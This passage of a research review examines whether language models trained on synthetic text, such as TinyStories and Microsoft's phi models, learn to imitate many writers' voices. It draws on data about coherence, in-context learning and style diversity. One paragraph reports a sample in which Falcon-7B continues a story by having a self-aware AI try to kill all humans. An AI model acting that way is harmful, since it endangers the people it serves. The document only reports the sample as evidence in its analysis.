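| LlamaTales-Jr | 2.2 | 92.7 | 89.5 |
| LlamaTales-GRE | 9.6 | 64.8 | 94.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 10.7 | 68.2 | 77.4 |

The models had between 262,000 and 33 million weights, not counting those for the vocabulary, and each wrote 1,000 continuations of short extracts. The largest model trained on LlamaTales-GRE wrote adult stories about as coherently as a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. It scored above 85 for coherence after one pass through the corpus, while the models trained on children's stories started lower and took longer to catch up. Small models can therefore learn to write coherently without being trained on easy language.

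Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick argue that regularity is what matters. To measure it, they counted the different short sequences of tokens in 100 million tokens of each corpus, and found far fewer in the synthetic stories than in the web text. They then divided the coherence of each model's output by that of its training text. This ratio was close to 1 for models trained on synthetic stories and much lower for those trained on web text.

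This is good evidence that easy language isn't important, but weaker evidence that regularity is the cause. The synthetic and human corpora differ in more than their short sequences. For example, the web pages have many more writers and subjects, and are themselves less coherent. A corpus by many writers will also contain more distinct sequences, so the effect of regularity is hard to separate here from the effect of having few sources.

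The study also comes closest to testing whether such models can continue text from a different source. When Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick gave models extracts from a corpus they had not been trained on, their output became much less coherent. For example, models trained on LlamaTales-GRE did poorly on openings from LlamaTales-Jr. The main exception was that models trained on TinyStories or LlamaTales-Jr stayed partly coherent when given extracts from the other collection.

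The same model wrote LlamaTales-Jr and LlamaTales-GRE, but for different readers. TinyStories was written for the same readers as LlamaTales-Jr, but by different models. Shared features of the text therefore seem to have mattered more than which model wrote it. This fits the view that a model generalises to new sources through habits they share with familiar ones.

However, coherence is only an indirect measure of voice, because a continuation can have either one without the other. The drop might also come from unfamiliar words or sentence structures, or from the models' small size. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick did not train a model on a mixture of their corpora. If a model of the same size trained on both adult and children's stories could continue either kind, size alone could not explain why the other models failed.

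### In-context learning and model size

To simulate a new writer, a model has to pick up a pattern from the passage it is given, an ability that tests of in-context learning measure more generally. Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, tested this ability in models trained on human-written text with a simple vocabulary. They took a large collection of web pages and books and kept only passages that consisted almost entirely of words from a list of 21,036 found in recordings of adults talking to children. The filtered text had a limited vocabulary but many writers. They trained two models, with 100 million and 165 million weights, on 22 billion tokens of this text.

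With no examples in the prompt, the larger model averaged 64% on standard tests of language and common sense, limited to questions in the same simple vocabulary. Pythia 1B, an open model with six times as many weights that was trained on ordinary text, averaged 62%. Muckatira and colleagues call this in-context learning, but answering a question without examples does not require a model to adapt to a pattern in the prompt.

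The test with examples does require this. It used seven of the eight original sets of questions, on which guessing would average about 44%.

| Model | No examples | 1 example | 2 examples | 3 examples | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified text, 165 million weights | 62% | 56% | 56% | 54% | 54% |
| Simplified text, 100 million weights | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% | 55% |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 50% | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% |
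| Pythia, 410 million weights | 54% | 55% | 53% | 56% | 54% |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 59% | 57% | 57% | 58% | 60% |

The examples did not help any of the models, and they appear to have made the larger of the two simplified-text models worse. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that the models were too small. The Pythia results support this, since the examples did not help those models either, although they were trained on unrestricted text by many writers. If a TinyStories model of similar size failed the same test, that would therefore be weak evidence about its corpus.

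How the researchers filtered the text could also have contributed. When a passage contained too many difficult words, they ended it and started a new one at the next sentence. For the 22-billion-token corpus, a passage could be as short as 32 tokens. In passages this short, inferring who is writing does little to improve a model's predictions. But the Pythia models' training text was not cut up this way, so size is the more likely explanation for the lack of improvement.

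Muckatira and colleagues leave open how large a model trained on simplified text must be to learn from examples. Finke and colleagues and Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick later trained similar models, but measured the quality of the models' stories instead.

Karvonen's chess model and Gibson and colleagues' two-layer transformers show that small models can make some kinds of inference, but chess moves and Markov chains are much simpler than English. The smallest GPT-2, with about 125 million weights, averaged only 4.3 out of 10 for consistency on Eldan and Li's story openings, even though its training text came from many writers. A model this small trained on ordinary web text has trouble maintaining one voice, let alone choosing between several.

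A fair comparison would therefore use two models of the same size, one trained on synthetic stories and the other on equally simple text by many people. The human text could come from Muckatira and colleagues' filtered corpus, if researchers reduced its vocabulary further and kept the passages as long as the stories. Both models could then continue passages by writers whose work was in neither corpus.

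## Models trained on textbook-style synthetic data

Microsoft's phi models also learned largely from text by other language models, but they are much bigger than the TinyStories models and can write about subjects beyond those of children's stories. If simulating personas requires text by many writers, and everything one model generates counts as text by a single writer, the phi models should be poor at adopting other people's voices. Microsoft has published several comparisons of its training data, but it designed them to improve reasoning, knowledge and programming.

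### How Microsoft varied the textbooks

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes Python code. Its training corpus contained about 7 billion tokens, of which about 6 billion were existing code that a classifier had selected for its educational value. GPT-3.5 wrote the rest as Python textbooks and a smaller set of exercises with solutions.

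Gunasekar and colleagues warn that simply asking a model for a textbook over and over produces a very repetitive collection, because models tend to write the most probable text. Eldan and Li had addressed this by requiring each story to include randomly chosen words. Gunasekar and colleagues instead varied the textbooks' topics and intended readers, and constrained the function names in the exercises.

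Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the method to ordinary language in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* with phi-1.5, a model the same size as phi-1. They added roughly 20 billion tokens of synthetic text about common sense and general knowledge, generated from 20,000 topics. They included samples of web text in the prompts to make the output more diverse. The only part of the corpus not generated by a language model was the 6 billion tokens of selected code from phi-1's training data.

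Most of these variations affect a text's topic or difficulty. A textbook for beginners uses different words from one for experts, so a model can benefit from inferring the intended reader. But both authors know the subject and want to explain it. The web samples could have introduced other voices, though Li and colleagues do not report how much of the samples' style survived.

### Synthetic text, web text and both

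Li and colleagues trained two more models with the same architecture to find out what web text contributes. One learned only from 95 billion tokens of filtered web text and code, and the other from a mixture of about 40% filtered web text, 40% new synthetic text and 20% phi-1's code data. None of the three models had post-training.

| Test | Synthetic text | Both | Filtered web text |
|---|---|---|---|
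| People's motives and reactions (SIQA) | 52.6% | 53.0% | 41.4% |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 47.6% | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Academic and general knowledge (MMLU) | 37.6% | 37.9% | 30.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.2% | 44.6% | under 3% |
| Python programming (HumanEval) | 34.1% | 41.4% | 17.2% |

The result on people's motives is the most relevant to simulation. A model trained on almost no human prose answered these questions better than one trained on text by a very large number of people. But the questions are about people in a described situation, so they test understanding of characters rather than writers. Microsoft had also generated some of the synthetic text to teach "theory of mind", the understanding that other people have their own beliefs and feelings. On HellaSwag, the test closest to continuing a passage, the three models scored almost the same.

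Filtering and differences in the amount of text complicate the comparison between a single writer and many. Li and colleagues filtered the web text with the technique from phi-1, which selected code for educational value. If it worked the same way on prose, it would have removed many of the angry, confused and joking writers, leaving the part of the web that most resembles a textbook. Training on synthetic text alone took about five passes through 30 billion tokens, while training on synthetic and web text together took three passes through 100 billion.

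### The textbook voice

Li and colleagues measured accuracy and toxicity but not range of voice. Their sample outputs give some idea of what a test of range might find. In one, the models continued a sentence in which a newly self-aware AI begins to say what it would do first. In the continuation by Falcon-7B, a model trained on web text, the AI tries to kill all humans. In phi-1.5's continuation, the AI tries to understand their motives, and the text then explains theory of mind and ends with a paragraph beginning "In conclusion".

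The speaker is still an AI but soon sounds like a textbook, which is the kind of drift we would expect from a model with one usual voice. However, this is a single example, which Li and colleagues chose to illustrate phi-1.5's lower toxicity. The web models did not play the part well either, since both Falcon-7B and Llama 2 ended up repeating one sentence.

Another pair of samples are a polite and a rude review of the same video game. The polite one calls the game "a terrible experience", and the rude one is hardly ruder. The rude one is also inconsistent about whose computer was affected, since the game first crashes "your laptop" and then puts "my computer" at risk. phi-1.5 seems to have had trouble with both the tone and the identity of the speaker, though a model with 1.3 billion weights might make these mistakes whatever text it was trained on.

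The toxicity results could also reflect a narrower range of voices. On 86 prompts designed to provoke offensive text, phi-1.5 failed 34 times, compared with 54 for Llama 2 and 50 for Falcon, both with 7 billion weights. Perhaps phi-1.5 had less opportunity to learn how bigots write. But some prompts had the form "This category of people is inferior because", and a model can complete such a sentence offensively without representing a bigot.

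### Rewriting the web in one style

phi-4 is a larger model, with 14 billion weights and about 10 trillion tokens of training. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe 50 broad types of synthetic data, most of them based on passages or questions from human sources. Models turned these into exercises, discussions and worked solutions, then criticised and revised their own drafts. Synthetic text made up 40% of training, rewritten web pages 15%, and ordinary web pages another 15%. The rest was code, some of it synthetic, and material such as books and academic papers.

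Abdin and colleagues explain that if a fact appears only in forum posts, a model may treat it as unlikely to come up in a conversation with an assistant, because the two kinds of text are so different in style. They therefore had a model rewrite web text, restating such facts in "the language style of an LLM". They regarded the link between a fact and the people who usually mention it as a problem, whereas a model that simulates writers depends on such links.

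Rewriting cannot add information about the original author. Let A be the author, W the original page and R the version that a generator model writes after reading only W. Then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; W)

where I is mutual information, as in the example of the barrister and the blogger. How much is lost depends on the rewriting. A restated forum post could keep its author's opinions but lose the spelling, slang and temper that went with them. A model trained on the result could still learn which opinions go together, but not how the people who hold them write.

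Abdin and colleagues also trained two 13-billion-weight models without ordinary web text and compared them with phi-3-medium, an earlier model trained on both web and synthetic text. The model trained only on synthetic text scored 12.1 points higher than phi-3-medium on Python programming but 14.8 points lower on trivia questions. The other model, for which half of the training text was rewritten web pages, scored 7.7 points lower on trivia. The synthetic text evidently left out many uncommon facts. It may also leave out uncommon kinds of people, but none of the benchmarks tested this.

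phi-4 itself can adapt to its prompt. On a set of classification tasks with many examples in the prompt, it scored 68.0 with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and 77.0 with 16,000. Qwen 2.5, an open model of the same size, scored 67.8 and 67.6. This shows that a model can learn from examples when much of its corpus is synthetic. But 15% of 10 trillion tokens is still 1.5 trillion tokens of ordinary web text, so phi-4 also learned from an enormous number of people.

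### Synthetic pretraining since phi-4

*Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a later model, smaller than phi-4, whose training corpus of 5 trillion tokens includes phi-4's synthetic data. Its developers also changed the filtering, the mathematics and code data, and the proportions of the mixture, so its scores do not isolate the effect of the synthetic text.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) presents a method of producing synthetic text for pretraining on trillions of tokens. The method rewrites web pages, for example as questions and answers or in a different style. If a generator rewrote each page in several styles, style would vary independently of subject, which could help a model learn to distinguish them. But the developers would have chosen the styles, which need not be associated with particular beliefs or aims in the way that people's writing styles are.

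*Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) applies the textbook approach to mid-training, a stage between the main training on text and post-training. It reports that organising synthetic text at the level of whole books improves results. If the authors differ, a model that infers who wrote a text can use that inference for longer in a whole book than in a short passage. The researchers trained one model per condition, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

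These projects aim to make training more efficient or raise benchmark scores. Published tests of these models' role-play, style range or output diversity before assistant tuning are hard to find.

### Can one generator count as many writers?

If a base model predicted web text perfectly, another model trained on enough documents it generated without instructions would learn the same things as it would from the original text. A single generator can therefore produce a varied corpus. Whether it does depends on how accurately it learned from its own training corpus, how its developers tuned it and what they ask it to write.

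Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, try to make synthetic data more varied by varying the requests sent to the generator model. They extracted a billion short descriptions of people from web data, a collection they call Persona Hub. A developer adds one description to each request so that the model writes, for example, a mathematical problem from that person's perspective. Ge and colleagues claim that the descriptions can reach almost every perspective within a language model.

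However, a billion descriptions are not equivalent to a billion writers, because each description is so short. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* reports that the collection has around 10 billion tokens, or about ten per person. Ten tokens are enough for "a retired nurse who breeds spaniels" but not for her opinions, education or way of arguing, so the generator has to supply those. If it gives every retired nurse the same opinions, a model trained on its output will learn a stereotype.

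*DeepPersona* (2025) criticises existing synthetic personas as shallow and proposes a way to generate much more detailed ones. On a personality test, its simulated citizens of various countries deviated 17% less from real data than citizens simulated by a language model in the usual way. However, a simulation can match a population's personality scores without matching how its members write.

Other studies have found that synthetic text is less varied than human text. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured how little the texts in a collection overlap in wording, on a scale where 100 means no overlap. Human text averaged 89.15 and synthetic text 79.60. As the collections grew, new words also appeared much faster in the human text than in the synthetic text from any of the models. Less overlap doesn't necessarily mean more writers, though, since one person with a large vocabulary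 could score higher than several people filling in the same form.

The repetition of particular habits is a better sign of a common style. *EPSVec* (2026) counted the different three-word openings in real film reviews and in reviews by language models. The tuned model used far fewer different openings than people did, and its share of new ones fell quickly as it wrote more reviews. Yet a language model acting as a judge rated the synthetic reviews higher in quality. A developer who selected training text by such ratings could make the repetition worse.

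*The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) treats text from one language model as having a single style. One of its remedies is to train a second model to make synthetic messages sound human. A general version of this model can produce only a limited set of styles, so another version also imitates examples of a real person's messages. The added variety then comes from people's writing instead of the generator.

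### Persona mixture models

Kang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that tuning narrows a generator's range. They call a model that represents the full range of human speakers a "persona mixture model", and they believe current base models come close to being one. Following Andreas, they expect a model to develop this ability when it learns to predict text by many people.

In Kang and colleagues' formula for a mixture of speakers, the posterior over the speaker's state z depends on the conversation so far. They argue that instruction tuning removes much of this dependence. A tuned model still adjusts some parts of z to the conversation, such as the speaker's goal, but keeps roughly the same personality throughout because its developers wanted a consistent voice.

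The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of seven open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 billion to 24 billion weights. Besides the Reddit threads and the two sets of AI chats, they used two collections of dialogues in which people work towards a practical goal, such as planning a trip. Every model wrote eight replies for each turn, more than 33,000 in total.

One test used perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If a model has learned how people reply, people's replies should be about as predictable to it as its own. This was roughly true of the base models. The tuned models had very low perplexity on their own replies but much higher perplexity on human ones. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* similarly reports median perplexities of 1.32 and 1.21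 for two Llama models on their own output.

Equal perplexity does not prove that a model has learned how people write. A model that gave every token the same probability would have the same perplexity on human text as on its own gibberish. The base models' scores of 0.95 to 0.97 on MAUVE, the measure of overlap, rule this out. MAUVE groups replies by content and gives a model a lower score if it misses kinds of reply that people give or produces kinds that people rarely give. The tuned models scored substantially lower on both the Reddit threads and the AI chats.

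In conversations about planning a trip, tuned models stated their preferences faster than humans did. Each simulated traveller had a private list of preferences. Human travellers expressed an average of 0.9 preferences per message, base models between 0.9 and 1.2, and tuned models between 2.8 and 6.6. In one example, the assistant asks how the traveller is. The human and the base model reply that they are fine, while the tuned model immediately asks for recommendations with outdoor seating.

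The differences were smaller when Kang and colleagues examined the purposes of successive turns, such as asking for something or giving information. They measured how far each model's three-turn sequences diverged from human ones, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. For the Mistral model with 24 billion weights, the base version scored 0.330 and the tuned version 0.346. For Qwen3, the scores were 0.331 and 0.389. Qwen2.5 was an exception, because its tuned version was slightly closer to people than its base version on three-turn sequences (0.321 compared with 0.325) and clearly closer on single turns (0.119 compared with 0.175).

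Some of the difference between the two versions could also come from their prompts. The base models continued the text of the conversation, whereas the tuned models received instructions to act as the user. But when a tuned model only chose among replies that a base model had written, the MAUVE scores were nearly as high as for the base model alone, so the loss of variety seems to occur mainly when the tuned model writes the replies.

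The kind of model that generates the text therefore matters. A developer who wanted many voices in a synthetic corpus could have a base model write the documents and a tuned model select from them. Microsoft's generators included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both tuned assistants.

### From the generator to the model it trains

Kang and colleagues measured what the generators write, not what another model would learn from it, so their results are indirect evidence about models such as phi-1.5. They also asked for conversational replies, and a model that imitates Reddit users badly might still write varied textbooks.

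Another reason for caution is that a corpus can vary between requests as well as within them. Let T be a generated text and R the request that produced it. If H is entropy, a measure of variety, then

H(T) = H(T | R) + I(T; R)

The first term on the right is the variety among texts that answer the same request. Kang and colleagues found that tuning reduces this variety, making a model's eight replies to one conversation more alike. The second term is the variety that comes from different requests, and developers can increase it by adding personas, topics and styles.

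A model trained on the texts never sees the requests that produced them, but inferring those requests helps it predict the text. A consistent generator could make this easier. If every request for a pedant produced the same distinctive character, a sentence or two would be enough to identify him. The trained model might then become very good at inferring which persona the generator was using but learn only a few caricatures.

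But different requests may not produce very different voices. If a generator used "whilst" almost equally often when writing as the barrister and as the blogger, a model trained on its output would gain very little from inferring who was writing. The MAUVE results suggest that this is a real danger, because the tuned models' replies covered less of the human range even though each collection included about a thousand different conversations.

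I would therefore count the phi textbooks as close to the work of one author, who covers many subjects for many readers but has much the same knowledge and aims throughout. A corpus generated with a persona in each request would be more varied, but how much more depends on whether the personas differ in the generated text, and a long list of persona descriptions doesn't guarantee that they will.

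### Other causes of a narrow voice

Even if a test found that phi models have a narrower range of voices than models trained on web text, the number of writers might not be the reason, because the developers changed several other things at the same time.

Gunasekar and colleagues trained models with 350 million weights on different versions of their Python data. A model trained on unfiltered code solved 12.2% of the test problems, and one trained on filtered code solved 17.7%. Adding the synthetic textbooks raised this to 20.1%. Most of the improvement in this comparison came from choosing which human text to keep. Filtering could also narrow a model's range of voices, even without synthetic text.

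Textbooks also leave out many subjects and occasions for writing. If a phi model wrote an unconvincing quarrel between neighbours, its corpus might have contained too few quarrels, regardless of how many people wrote the corpus. Size matters too, and phi-1.5 had less than a fifth as many weights as the Llama and Falcon models in the toxicity comparison. Phi-4's training went through its synthetic text almost 14 times but its ordinary web text only about once, which could encourage the model to memorise the synthetic style.

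Post-training makes the corpus's contribution even harder to identify. Abdin and colleagues found that it largely closed the gap between phi-4's chosen mixture and mixtures with more synthetic text. They compared benchmark scores, but post-training could also hide differences in voice. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that it would narrow phi-4's range even if people had written the whole corpus. phi-1.5 avoids this problem because Microsoft released it without post-training, but there is no matching model trained on textbooks about the same subjects by many human authors.
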